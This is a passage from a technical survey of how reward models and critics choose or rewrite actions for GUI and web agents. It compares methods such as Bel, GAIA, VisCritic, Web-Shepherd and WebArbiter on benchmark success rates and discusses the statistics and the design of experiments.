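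Fan and colleagues chose the threshold τ and the margin m for each policy on labelled steps from AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone and tablet tasks. For their main policy, GUI-R1-3B, the best setting was τ = 0.8 and m = 0. With m = 0, the margin condition always holds, because the highest score cannot be lower than the greedy action's, so the rule takes the highest-scoring candidate whenever the greedy action scores below 0.8. Across 45 settings, changing the margin moved the average gain by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, while changing the threshold moved it by 2.3 to 3.3. The rule beat the greedy action at all 45 settings for all three main policies.

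The threshold makes sense because the highest of several noisy scores is often highest partly by luck. Always taking the top-scoring candidate changed far more steps than the rule did and gave no better results. CATTS calls its arbiter only when the votes are split, but Bel can overturn an action that eight of the nine proposals agree on if Jev scores it poorly.

For GUI-R1-3B's candidates, Jev's scores differed from the observed share of right actions by 0.19 on average, so a threshold of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that an action is right. This matters little for selection, because Fan and colleagues tuned the threshold on labelled steps, but a developer should not reuse the threshold with a different judge.

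### Results on recorded steps

Fan and colleagues tested three policies on six sets of recorded steps from mobile, web and desktop screens. A click counts as correct if its distance from the recorded point is within 14% of the screen, which is generous. They also used Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version of Mind2Web with screenshots, where the click must land inside the correct element and the operation and any text must match. They did not tune any thresholds on Multimodal-Mind2Web.

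The table shows step success for each selector. Every selector chose from the same candidates.

| Selector | Six sets: GUI-R1-3B | Six sets: GUI-R1-7B | Six sets: Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mind2Web: GUI-R1-3B | Mind2Web: GUI-R1-7B | Mind2Web: Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy action | 60.7% | 65.4% | 46.7% | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 61.5% | 65.5% | 48.3% | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
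| CATTS | 61.7% | 65.9% | 51.8% | 42.3% | 48.4% | 21.1% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 (trained) | 61.9% | 66.0% | 53.0% | 39.3% | 48.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (prompted) | 62.8% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (prompted) | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 41.1% | 49.3% | 23.6% |
| Bel | 65.4% | 68.2% | 58.8% | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

Bel's lead over every other selector in the table is larger than chance would explain. The generous scoring doesn't explain it either, because GUI-R1-3B gained more under Mind2Web's stricter rules (12.8 points) than on the six sets (4.7 points).

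On Mind2Web, at least one of GUI-R1-3B's candidate actions was right on 63.2% of steps. Dividing step success by this coverage gives a selection accuracy of about 80% for Bel, 67% for voting and 60% for the greedy action. Whole tasks remain hard even with Bel, which raised the share of AndroidControl tasks in which GUI-R1-3B got every step right from 8.6% to 11.2%.

Part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's large gain came from repairing broken output. On each of the six sets, 17% to 43% of its greedy answers did not follow the required format. Replacing each of these answers with the first well-formed candidate raised step success from 46.7% to 50.4% without any judge. WebOperator's largest gain also came from rejecting invalid actions.

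For GUI-R1-3B, Bel's gain grew with each doubling up to eight samples, but sixteen did no better than eight. Majority voting gained little at any number of samples.

### Stronger policies and stronger judges

Bel's advantage over voting nearly disappears with a much larger policy. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B's greedy action was right on 67.8% of steps across the six sets, and Bel raised this to 73.0%. Region voting, which executes the click nearest the centre of the area where most of the sampled clicks overlap, reached 72.7% without a judge. On Mind2Web, the figures were 56.9% for the greedy action, 60.7% for region voting and 60.9% for Bel. A developer with a strong policy should therefore try region voting before adding a judge.

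When Qwen3-VL-235B judged actions proposed by the smaller GUI-R1-3B, step success was 62.5%, about five points lower than when Qwen3-VL-235B acted alone. On Mind2Web the gap was almost 16 points. Pairing a small policy with a large judge therefore makes sense only if it is cheaper or faster than the large model alone by enough to justify the lower success rate. This problem does not arise with Jev because it can only choose among options that something else provides.

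The 235B Qwen judge also did no better than the 8B one, probably because of how it was scored. The 8B judge's score came from the probability of its answer, while the 235B judge had to write a number from 0 to 100. Four values made up 82% of the larger judge's scores, and 95 alone made up 56%. Candidates therefore often tied, as they do with Web-Shepherd's plain verdicts.

### How the judge receives the click

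Fan and colleagues tested whether drawing the click on the screenshot matters by giving Jev less information about GUI-R1-3B's candidates. With only a text description of the action, Bel kept a small part of its gain. Adding the screenshot but leaving the click as coordinates recovered more, and only the drawn mark gave the full gain. The style of the mark made little difference. Circles of half or double the size, an outline and a green circle all gave gains of 4.4 to 4.9 points on the five sets not used for tuning.

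This may explain why adding screenshots lowered Web-Shepherd's accuracy. If the image doesn't show where the candidate action would take place, the model has to match the action's element number to a location on the screen. Marked screenshots might therefore help text-based reward models too, though the ablation covers only one judge and one policy.

A mark is not enough by itself. The prompted Qwen judges and GUI-Critic-R1 received the same marks and still chose worse than Jev.

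### Live tests

Fan and colleagues also ran Bel live in Android emulators on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps, and MiniWoB++, which has 92 short tasks on small artificial web pages. They ran each task three times with two new policies, keeping the thresholds chosen for GUI-R1-3B. Bel completed more tasks than either the greedy action or majority voting in all four combinations of policy and benchmark.

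| Policy and benchmark | Lead over voting, 95% interval | Steps changed | Stops overruled | Steps per attempt, greedy | Steps per attempt, Bel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 6.6 to 13.5 points | 51% | 88% | 17.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniWoB++ | 5.4 to 15.6 points | 39% | 87% | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AndroidWorld | 2.9 to 11.5 points | 23% | 76% | 14.5 | 14.7 |
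| Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniWoB++ | 0.7 to 10.1 points | 27% | 92% | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The "stops overruled" column counts only steps where the greedy action would have ended the task and another candidate was available. Voting overruled at most a quarter of these. Overruling stops probably explains part of the live gain, since premature endings are a common cause of failure. But an agent that keeps going after finishing a real purchase might place a second order. Fan and colleagues do not report how many of the overruled stops were correct.

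The live tests give weaker evidence that Jev is a better judge than a general model. Jev beat the prompted Qwen3-VL-8B judge in all four combinations, but only one lead, of 6.5 points, was clear. The other three could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues did not run Bel on WebArena or on live websites, so the evidence for Bel on realistic web tasks comes only from recorded steps.

### Critics trained on agents' own mistakes

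In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a visual critic specifically for choosing actions. They ran two versions of the agent UI-TARS on recorded phone tasks from AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, and labelled each action by comparing it with the recorded one. This gave about 270,000 examples, split almost evenly between right and wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer "correct" or "wrong" in a single token. Finally, they added about 81,000 actions that the agents had taken under this critic's guidance and trained a second critic, ICM-r2.

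Wang and colleagues argue that real mistakes make better training data than artificial ones, such as clicks at random places. *OS-Oracle* (2025) analyses how agents typically fail, then constructs artificial mistakes of the same kinds from recorded attempts. GAIA's labels, like Web-Shepherd's, still count some valid actions as wrong.

GAIA executes the candidate with the highest confidence among those the critic labels correct. If the critic labels none correct, the agent takes its first proposal. Suppose the first proposal is the greedy action and scores 0.85, while another candidate scores 0.90. GAIA switches to the other candidate, but Bel with τ = 0.8 does not. If the scores are instead 0.20 and 0.40, GAIA keeps the first proposal and Bel switches.

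With eight candidates per step, GAIA's critics helped most on AndroidControl tasks where the agent had only the overall goal:

| Agent | No critic | First critic | ICM-r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 55.8% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| UI-TARS 1.0 (7B) | 58.2% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 60.6% | 63.4% | 63.8% |
| Closed version of UI-TARS 1.5 | 62.4% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 17.0% | 18.8% |

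The two 7B UI-TARS agents improved the most, which fits the idea that a critic works best on the kinds of mistakes it was trained on. Their samples may also have included more correct alternatives. The second round of training added only 0.9 points on average, and almost nothing when the agents received an instruction for each step.

### What Bel shows about specialised training

GUI-Critic-R1, which Wanyan and colleagues released in 2025, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to diagnose a proposed action before execution. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it raised GUI-R1-3B's step success on the six sets by only 1.2 points, even though part of its training data came from one of them, GUI-Odyssey. It ranked a right candidate above a wrong one 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 71% for Jev. When the two candidates were different types of action, GUI-Critic-R1 ranked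 them correctly 52% of the time and Jev 72%. This suggests that training a critic to diagnose single actions doesn't necessarily teach it to rank them.

ICM-r2 is a stronger rival. On Mind2Web, it raised GUI-R1-3B's step success to 45.3%, while Bel raised it to 50.8%. On ScreenSpot, where a click must land inside a named element, ICM-r2 scored 81.8%, Bel 88.1%, and the greedy action 81.7%. ICM-r2's training labels accepted any click within 14% of the screen of the recorded point, so its training did little to teach such precision. Fan and colleagues left ICM-r2 out of the comparison on the six sets because it had trained on data from the benchmarks behind three of them. They therefore showed that Bel beats ICM-r2 on unfamiliar tasks, but did not compare the two on the tasks ICM-r2 was built for.

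Bel involves no training of its own, but Jev is a trained model. Tang and Zheng (2026) report in *Typed Decision Models* that TypeSafe trained Jev with reinforcement learning to produce calibrated decisions, and that its architecture, training data and reward are not public. A later study using the same version as Bel, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), was also done without access to these details. Jev may have been trained on labelled GUI actions, and it may be far larger than the 7B critics. Comparing Jev with those critics therefore cannot separate the value of specialised training from the effects of size, data and base model.

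A fair test would compare the same model before and after training on web actions. WebArbiter's ablation did this for text, and training helped a great deal. Bel is best read as evidence that a good general judge can beat a narrow critic outside the critic's domain. A developer should try a general judge with marked screenshots before collecting hundreds of thousands of labels.

Training may still supply knowledge that a better view of the screen cannot. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* classified 63 errors made by its critic, which works from screenshots. In 41.3% of them, the critic lacked knowledge of how the application worked, such as which menu held a setting. Misreading the screen or the effect of a click caused 22.2%, and overlooking a requirement in the instruction caused 19.0%. Marking the click more clearly on the screenshot would mainly help with the misreadings.

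### Comparing the screen before and after

VisCritic can detect a click that did nothing because it waits for the result. The same vision encoder divides the screenshots from before and after the action into patches and turns each patch into a vector. If F_i and F′_i are the vectors for patch i before and after, the change is Δ_i = F′_i − F_i, and its weight is

α_i = exp(‖Δ_i‖ / β) / Σ_j exp(‖Δ_j‖ / β)

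where β is learned. Patches that changed a lot get the most weight. The critic combines the changes with the action and the instruction, and predicts whether the action succeeded, how much progress it made and what kind of error occurred, such as a wrong target or no effect. If the predicted chance of success is below 0.5, the agent can retry or go back.

Qian built about 202,000 training examples from existing recordings without new human labels. The negative examples include real screen changes matched with the wrong action, and pairs of nearly identical screens that represent clicks with no effect.

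On WebArena, which was not in the training data, VisCritic raised a Qwen2.5-VL agent's success rate from 22.8% to 29.4%. GUI-Critic-R1, which Qian reimplemented for the comparison, raised it to 26.5%. The two also differ in when they intervene, so the 2.9-point gap may not be due to visual comparison alone.

Qian's Mind2Web result, a rise from 47.3% to 54.1%, is harder to interpret. The recorded next screen shows the result of the annotator's action, so a critic that compares the agent's proposal with that screen may get a hint about the right answer. Qian gives a similar warning about AITW, a set of recorded Android tasks, but classifies Mind2Web as interactive.

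VisCritic's check after execution adds only 66 milliseconds per step, but it runs too late to prevent a payment or a deletion. On 34 AndroidWorld tasks with the agent ShowUI, removing this check lowered success from 24.8% to 21.4%, a difference of about one task. VisCritic can also score candidates before execution if another model predicts the resulting screens. Animations, advertisements and slow-loading content can cause errors in the comparison, and it can miss small changes such as a counter going from 3 to 4, which may be the only sign that an item was added to the shopping cart.

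## What selection by reward model does to task success

Ranking recorded actions well is useful only if it helps an agent finish more tasks. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter both tested this on WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o as the policies. Their main reward models raised the success rate by 8 to 17 percentage points over the policy alone. Most of that improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and both policies are far weaker than current ones.

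### Web-Shepherd in a live browser

Kim and colleagues gave the reward model five candidate actions at each step and executed the one with the highest score. They ran the agents in BrowserGym, a test environment that resets the websites and stops one task's changes from affecting another. The table shows the success rates on all 165 tasks, apparently from one run each.

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini policy | GPT-4o policy |
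|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% | not tested |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% | 39.4% |

Web-Shepherd 8B raised the number of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 39 to 57, and the number GPT-4o completed from 52 to 65. A small change in step accuracy could produce gains of this size. If every task took ten steps and errors were independent, raising step accuracy from about 87% to 90% would be enough to produce GPT-4o-mini's improvement.

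Web-Shepherd gained 10.9 points over the policy alone, though the paper's abstract reads as if it beat the prompted judge by that much at a tenth of the cost. Its lead over the prompted judge with a checklist is 10.3 points, the figure on Kim and colleagues' project page. The cost estimate is for the 3B model, which gained 8.5 points.

### Why a weak judge can do harm

Without a checklist, the prompted judge reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 39 to 26. Selection can lower success because it ignores how often the policy proposed each action. Suppose 14 of the policy's 20 samples propose the right action and the other six are spread over four wrong ones. A single sample is right 70% of the time, but a judge that picks at random among the five distinct actions is right only 20% of the time. Kim and colleagues break ties by frequency, which helps only when the judge gives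 equal scores.

The two papers report opposite effects from adding a prompted GPT-4o-mini judge to the GPT-4o policy. Kim and colleagues found that the judge, apparently using a checklist, lowered the number of completed tasks from 52 to 44. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 1.1 points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The judges also probably worked differently, since Zhang and colleagues prompt theirs to compare actions instead of rating them against a checklist. The safest reading is that this judge made little difference to GPT-4o.

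GPT-4o-mini was the only prompted judge in either live test. On WebPRMBench's recorded WebArena steps, a prompted GPT-5 ranked the right action first slightly more often than WebArbiter 7B did. The live results therefore show that a trained judge beats a small prompted one, but not whether it would beat a strong one.

### How much could be luck

With 165 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for Web-Shepherd 8B's gain is about 1 to 21 points with GPT-4o-mini and −2 to 18 points with GPT-4o. Only the gain with GPT-4o-mini is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and only narrowly.

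That calculation does not account for both agents attempting the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed, and is usually more sensitive. On WebArena-Lite, for example, Gan and colleagues added written guidance to a GPT 5.5 agent limited to 25 steps, and 20 failures became successes while 14 successes became failures. The net gain of six tasks was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.39).

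If Web-Shepherd changed about as many outcomes, its net gain of 18 tasks with GPT-4o-mini would mean roughly 26 gained and 8 lost (p = 0.003). Its net gain of 13 with GPT-4o would mean roughly 24 gained and 11 lost (p = 0.04). Confirming this would require task-by-task results, but Kim and colleagues report only totals by site.

Both policies completed more tasks with either size of Web-Shepherd, by 9 to 18 tasks, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance alone. But the two sizes share the same baseline run for each policy, so an unlucky baseline would inflate both of that policy's gains.

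Single-run results can also be consistently too high. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports a single-run result and a three-run average for four agents on three desktop applications. All twelve single-run results are higher than the matching averages. A run picked at random would fall below the average about half the time, so these were probably the best runs. There is no sign that Kim and colleagues chose their runs this way, but repeating their runs would settle the question.

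### WebArbiter's results

Zhang and colleagues used the same two policies, again with five candidates per step, and had WebArbiter 7B choose one by knockout. They report success rates of 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 47.0% with GPT-4o, compared with 34.3% and 40.7% for Web-Shepherd 8B.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' totals because Zhang and colleagues average the success rates of the five sites. This makes each forum task count more than twice as much as each shopping task and raises Web-Shepherd's result with GPT-4o from 39.4% to 40.7%. Zhang and colleagues copied the results for Web-Shepherd and for the policies alone from the earlier paper.

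WebArbiter's percentages also imply a smaller set of tasks than the full WebArena-Lite. Its 36.84% on the forum, for example, is 7 out of 19, but WebArena-Lite has 21 forum tasks. Across the five sites, the percentages fit 155 tasks instead of 165, with GPT-4o-mini completing 63 and GPT-4o completing 72. Zhang and colleagues' release on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 72 search trajectories from WebArena-Lite, which matches GPT-4o's total.

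When every task counts equally, WebArbiter leads Web-Shepherd by 6.1 points with GPT-4o-mini and 7.1 with GPT-4o. If WebArbiter had failed all ten missing tasks, its leads would shrink to 3.6 and 4.2 points, or six and seven tasks. Chance could explain any of these leads. The abstract of the conference version by Zhang and colleagues claims a lead of up to 7.2 points, while the April 2026 revision claims 6.4, the difference between the site averages with GPT-4o.

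Copying a baseline score from another paper is risky because the software around the model strongly affects the score. Gan and colleagues' GPT 5.5 agents passed the automatic checker on 43 to 51 of the 165 tasks, no better than the 52 that Kim and colleagues report for GPT-4o alone. GPT 5.5 is a much stronger model, so a difference in set-up, such as the prompt or the step limit, almost certainly explains the result.

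WebArbiter is better compared with the prompted judge, because Zhang and colleagues ran both themselves and the percentages for both are consistent with the same 155 tasks. WebArbiter completed 63 tasks to the prompted judge's 38 with GPT-4o-mini as the policy, and 72 to 50 with GPT-4o. These leads of 16 and 14 percentage points are both larger than chance would explain, even without a paired test, and are the best evidence from live runs that training a reward model for the web improves action selection.

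### Which websites benefit

The next table converts the published percentages back into completed tasks. The WebArbiter columns cover slightly fewer tasks on four of the sites.

| Site | Tasks | GPT-4o-mini alone | With Web-Shepherd 8B | GPT-4o alone | With Web-Shepherd 8B | Tasks for WebArbiter | GPT-4o-mini with WebArbiter | GPT-4o with WebArbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 45 | 17 | 20 |
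| Store management | 35 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Forum | 21 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 19 | 7 | 10 |
| GitLab | 32 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 15 | 30 | 14 | 17 |
| Map | 31 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 165 | 39 | 57 | 52 | 65 | 155 | 63 | 72 |

Web-Shepherd's largest gain was in store management with GPT-4o-mini, where the number of successful tasks doubled from 8 to 16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checklists work well there because the tasks follow standard patterns. Getting a sales report, for instance, usually involves opening the reports page, setting the dates and running the report, and a checklist can list those steps in advance.

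Nearly all of WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd comes from shopping, which accounts for five of the six extra tasks completed with GPT-4o-mini and six of the seven with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much searching and interpretation shopping tasks require, where an action that looks relevant may not help. They also point out that WebArbiter nearly doubled the baseline on the map site, but Web-Shepherd completed one more map task than WebArbiter with each policy. WebArbiter's percentage is higher there because it was tested on fewer map tasks, only 26.

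On GitLab, GPT-4o completed 18 of 32 tasks without selection, 15 with Web-Shepherd 8B, and 13 with Kim and colleagues' prompted judge. WebArbiter's 17 out of 30 is almost the same rate as the policy alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that GitLab offers many equivalent routes to a goal, which a checklist may not cover. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4o was already better on GitLab than on any other site, so a judge had fewer bad choices to correct and more chances to replace a good choice with a worse one.

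Each site has only 19 to 46 tasks, so these patterns are only suggestive. The largest change in the ten such comparisons for Web-Shepherd 8B, a gain of eight tasks in store management, is borderline significant even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

### The missing vote

Kim and colleagues' five candidates are the most frequent of 20 samples, so a vote has already filtered them, which the unaided policy does not benefit from. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra samples and not from the reward model. Neither results table includes an agent that simply executes the most frequent action, which would help test this.

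The prompted judge is not a good substitute for this control, even though it chose from candidates produced in the same way, because a poor judge can cancel the gain from voting. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, voting alone added about four points for a different policy. If voting added as much for GPT-4o-mini, Web-Shepherd would still account for more than half of the 10.9 points.

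### Average success and reliability

A success rate is an average over tasks and does not show whether the agent can repeat a success. If the agent completes task i in a single attempt with probability q_i, its expected success rate is the average of q_i, and the expected share of tasks it completes in all of k independent attempts is the average of q_i^k.

Suppose two agents both have a success rate of 40%. One always completes the same 40% of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 40% chance on every task. If each agent attempts every task three times, the first succeeds all three times on 40% of tasks, but the second on only 6.4%. Someone who wants an agent to place the same order every week would much prefer the first, provided it can do that task.

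The live tests of Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter do not measure the share of tasks an agent completes on every attempt. Lee and colleagues and Fan and colleagues ran each task three times, but their main results are averages. The effect of selection on this kind of reliability therefore seems to be unknown.

Selection could make an agent more consistent, because always taking the highest-scoring candidate removes some of the randomness in sampling. It could also make failures more consistent, since retrying will not help if the reward model makes the same scoring error on a page each time.

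### Current agents are much stronger

The policies in these experiments date from 2024, and agents have improved a lot since then. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning completed 73.9% of WebArena-Verified tasks, while Kimi-K3, a general-purpose model, completed 71.6%. On the original WebArena, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 71.6% for OpAgent with Gemini 3 Pro and 71.2% for ColorBrowserAgent with GPT-5. That survey attributes such scores to the model and its surrounding software together.

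The newer *WebArena-Pro* has more varied tasks. About a third involve more than one application, and about a quarter need information from audio or video. In its November 2026 results, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best score, completing 62.3% of the tasks. The best score with a generic browser agent was 30.3%, but the models also differed, so the gap is not due to the software alone.

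A strong policy leaves a reward model few mistakes to fix. The best NorthCUA agent made 14,604 decisions over 812 tasks, an average of 18 per task. If errors were independent and no mistake could be undone, its success rate of 73.9% would correspond to a step accuracy of about 98.3%. Raising the success rate to 80% would require a step accuracy of 98.8%, so the reward model would have to fix about a quarter of the policy's mistakes while adding almost none of its own.

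WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd are not very accurate on recorded steps. Choosing in a live browser is easier, but even there a judge could make a strong policy worse. This would happen if the judge is right 90% of the time when the candidates differ, but the policy's first choice is right 95% of the time on those steps. With strong policies, it makes more sense to override the first choice only when the evidence against it is clear, as Bel does.

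There seems to be no published live test of Web-Shepherd or WebArbiter with a leading 2026 policy. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* trained new action rankers in 2026 but compared them with WebArbiter on recorded steps. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' recorded-step tests with Qwen3-VL-235B, in which Bel barely outperformed voting. The gains measured with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how much selection would help a current agent.

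### Using step rewards to train the policy

Developers can also use step rewards to train the policy to propose better actions. Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work, but *OpAgent* (2026) describes an agent trained on a mix of rewards. Rules check whether each step was valid and useful, for instance by detecting redundant actions, and a separate judge scores the whole attempt from its screenshots. OpAgent scores 71.6% on WebArena, but it is unclear how much the step rewards contributed because the system also relies on Gemini 3 Pro.

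*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* isolates the effect better, though on desktop software. With outcome rewards alone, every action in an attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones. The method adds a second term, so the credit for action t is

A_t = (R − μ_R) / σ_R + 0.5 × (r_t − μ_r) / σ_r

R is the outcome reward for the whole attempt, and r_t is the reward for a single action. The means μ and standard deviations σ come from eight attempts at the same task. A useful action in a failed attempt therefore receives a smaller penalty than a harmful one.

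The policy was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and the tests covered three applications from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Averaged over three runs, the success rate was 22.6% before training, 30.4% after training on outcome rewards alone, and 34.5% with step rewards added. The outcome reward produced about two thirds of this total improvement. When the step rewards came from an existing method, SeekJudge, the success rate was 31.4%. Some developers don't use step rewards. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), a web agent earns a reward of 1 only if its output follows the required format and a judge rules the finished attempt a success.

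Selection probably adds less to a policy trained on step rewards, especially if the same reward model is used for both training and selection. Training makes the policy favour actions that the reward model scores highly, so its first choice will more often be the one the reward model would have picked. Where the reward model is wrong, the policy may learn the same mistake, and selection by that model cannot correct it. A different judge, or one with extra information such as a predicted next page, would have more to add. Selection could also help on unfamiliar websites, where training has had less effect on the policy. None of these experiments tests this directly by running a policy trained on step rewards with and without selection.

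## Rewriting an action after the reward model's critique

Selection fails whenever none of the policy's candidates is right. Refinement can avoid this limit by having the policy rewrite an action using the reward model's critique. If the critique identifies something the policy missed, the rewrite can be an action the policy would rarely have sampled.

Rewriting an action after a critique could help a great deal on a hard page. Suppose the policy has a 5% chance of proposing the right action. Five samples then have only a 23% chance of including it. If a critique raises the chance to 30% for each of two rewrites, the original action and the two rewrites together have a 53% chance of including the right one. However, the measured gains are small, and it is unclear how much of them comes from the critiques.

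### Web-Shepherd's procedure

In Kim and colleagues' refinement experiment, the policy proposes one action at each step and Web-Shepherd scores it. If the score is lower than the previous step's, refinement begins:

1. The policy reads Web-Shepherd's critique and its verdict on each checklist item, but not the score.
2. The policy rewrites the action, and Web-Shepherd scores the new version.
3. If the score has risen, the policy reads the new critique and rewrites the action once more.
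4. The browser executes the highest-scoring of the two or three versions.

Under the published rule, rewriting continues only if the reward is higher than at "the previous step", which could mean the previous version of the action or the previous action in the browser. The list above is based on the first reading, under which the policy gets a second rewrite only if the first one raised the reward.

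The trigger also has gaps. The first action of a task has no earlier reward to fall below, so it presumably goes unchecked, even though a wrong start can spoil everything after it. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites actions after simulating their results, and its example is a mistake at the first step. Web-Shepherd's trigger can also miss a bad action that follows an even worse one.

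Noise probably triggers many of the rewrites. Failed attempts typically have flat scores, which random variation alone would lower on about half of the steps, while the steadily rising scores of successful attempts would fall less often. The trigger therefore causes more rewrites in attempts that are going badly, even when it does not identify the step that went wrong. Kim and colleagues do not report how often it fired.

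Refinement uses much less computation than selection. Over a ten-step task, refinement needs 10 to 28 proposals and scores each once, while selection draws 200 samples and scores 50 candidates.

### A useful critique and a misleading one

The shopper wants the cheapest blue kettle in stock, and the agent has just filtered the list by colour, an action that scored 0.40. The table shows what might happen at the next two steps, with invented scores.

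| Step | Score to beat | Version | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Original | Open the first kettle on the list | 0.38 |
| A | | First rewrite | Sort by price, lowest first | **0.54** |
| A | | Second rewrite | Open the kettle with the largest discount | 0.47 |
| B | 0.54 | Original | Scroll down | 0.51 |
| B | | First rewrite | Tick "Pick up today" | **0.62** |
| B | | Second rewrite | Open the first kettle still listed | 0.58 |

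According to Web-Shepherd's critique at step A, opening the first kettle does not help find the cheapest because the list is not sorted by price. The policy rewrites the action to sort the list instead. Its second rewrite is worse, but this does no harm because the browser executes the highest-scoring version.

At step B, the three cheapest kettles are out of stock and the cheapest available one is further down the page, so scrolling is the right action. Web-Shepherd scores scrolling too low, and its critique recommends a stock filter, which this shop does not have. The policy picks the closest filter it can find, which shows only kettles that are ready for collection. Web-Shepherd counts this as progress on the stock subgoal and scores it highest, but the filter hides the kettle the shopper wanted because that kettle is available only for delivery.

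Without refinement, the agent would have scrolled and found the kettle. The final comparison does not catch the mistake, because the model that gave the bad advice also scores the result. Kim and colleagues saw both kinds of error in live runs, and also saw Web-Shepherd overlook the effects of earlier actions. A critique with that error could lead the policy to repeat a completed step.

Rewriting could also raise the score without improving the action. Web-Shepherd receives the policy's thought along with the action, and the policy may repeat the critique's reasoning in its new thought. Web-Shepherd may then give the rewrite a higher score because the thought repeats its critique. Scoring the original and rewritten actions without their thoughts would show how often this happens.

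### What refinement added

Kim and colleagues tested refinement on WebArena-Lite with GPT-4o-mini as the policy. The success rate rose from 23.64% to 26.67% with the 3B reward model and to 27.88% with the 8B model. The table gives these results as numbers of completed tasks.

| Site | Tasks | No refinement | Refinement, 3B | Refinement, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Store management | 35 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
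| Forum | 21 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GitLab | 32 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Map | 31 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 165 | 39 | 44 | 46 |

The forum had the largest gain in percentage points, from 19% to 33% with the 8B model, but that is only three tasks, and there was no gain with the 3B model. Store management improved with both models, by three and four tasks. Selection with the 8B model also helped GPT-4o-mini most on that site, so Web-Shepherd's judgments may be more reliable there.

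Chance could explain the overall gains. With the 3B model, the net gain is five tasks. Even if refinement caused no new failures, a paired test would give p = 0.06. With the 8B model, the agent completed one task fewer on the map site, so the best case is eight tasks gained and one lost (p = 0.04). One more loss, offset by one more gain, would push p above 0.05. Repeated runs of a web agent normally differ by more tasks than that. The benchmark's checker also makes errors of a similar size. Gan and colleagues found that it had missed 9 to 14 successes in each of their GPT 5.5 settings.

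With selection among five candidates, the agent completed 53 tasks using the 3B model and 57 using the 8B, so refinement achieved a little over a third of selection's gain. Some of this difference comes from the number of proposals. Kim and colleagues did not compare the two methods with equal compute, so their results don't show which is better for a developer who can generate only two or three proposals per step. They also did not try refinement with GPT-4o as the policy, or combine it with five-candidate selection. One way to combine the two would be to pick the best of five candidates and ask for a rewrite only if it still scores poorly.

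### The missing control

Unlike the plain agent, the refined agent reads a critique and gets up to three proposals, from which the reward model picks the best. Choosing among several proposals could produce the whole gain by itself. If the policy has a 40% chance of proposing the right action on some page, three independent samples have 78% coverage. A judge with 80% selection accuracy would then raise step accuracy from 40% to 63%, even if the policy never read the critique.

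Separating these effects would take a few more runs, all using the same trigger:

| What happens after a fall in the score | What the run would measure |
|---|---|
| The policy draws two more samples, and Web-Shepherd picks the best of the three | Selection alone |
| The policy sees its action and a request to reconsider, but no critique, and Web-Shepherd picks the best | Reconsidering, plus selection |
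| The policy reads the critique, and the browser executes the last version regardless of its score | The critique, without selection |

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compares ordinary refinement with a control that removes the critic, so the second model revises the first answer without feedback.

The closest evidence for web tasks comes from *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains a critic alongside the policy so that its critiques keep up with the policy's changing mistakes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the policy attempted a task once, then eight more times with or without the critic's diagnosis. Late in training, attempts made with the diagnosis earned 7.54 more reward on average than the first attempt, and those made without it earned 0.23 more.

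That is good evidence that a critique can provide useful information. But the small gain without a critique is expected, since a second attempt by the same policy should be no better on average than the first. The benefit of resampling comes from picking the best attempt, which an average does not measure. The critic also diagnosed whole attempts after they had ended, while Web-Shepherd has the harder task of judging a single action before seeing its result.

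### An earlier test with predicted pages

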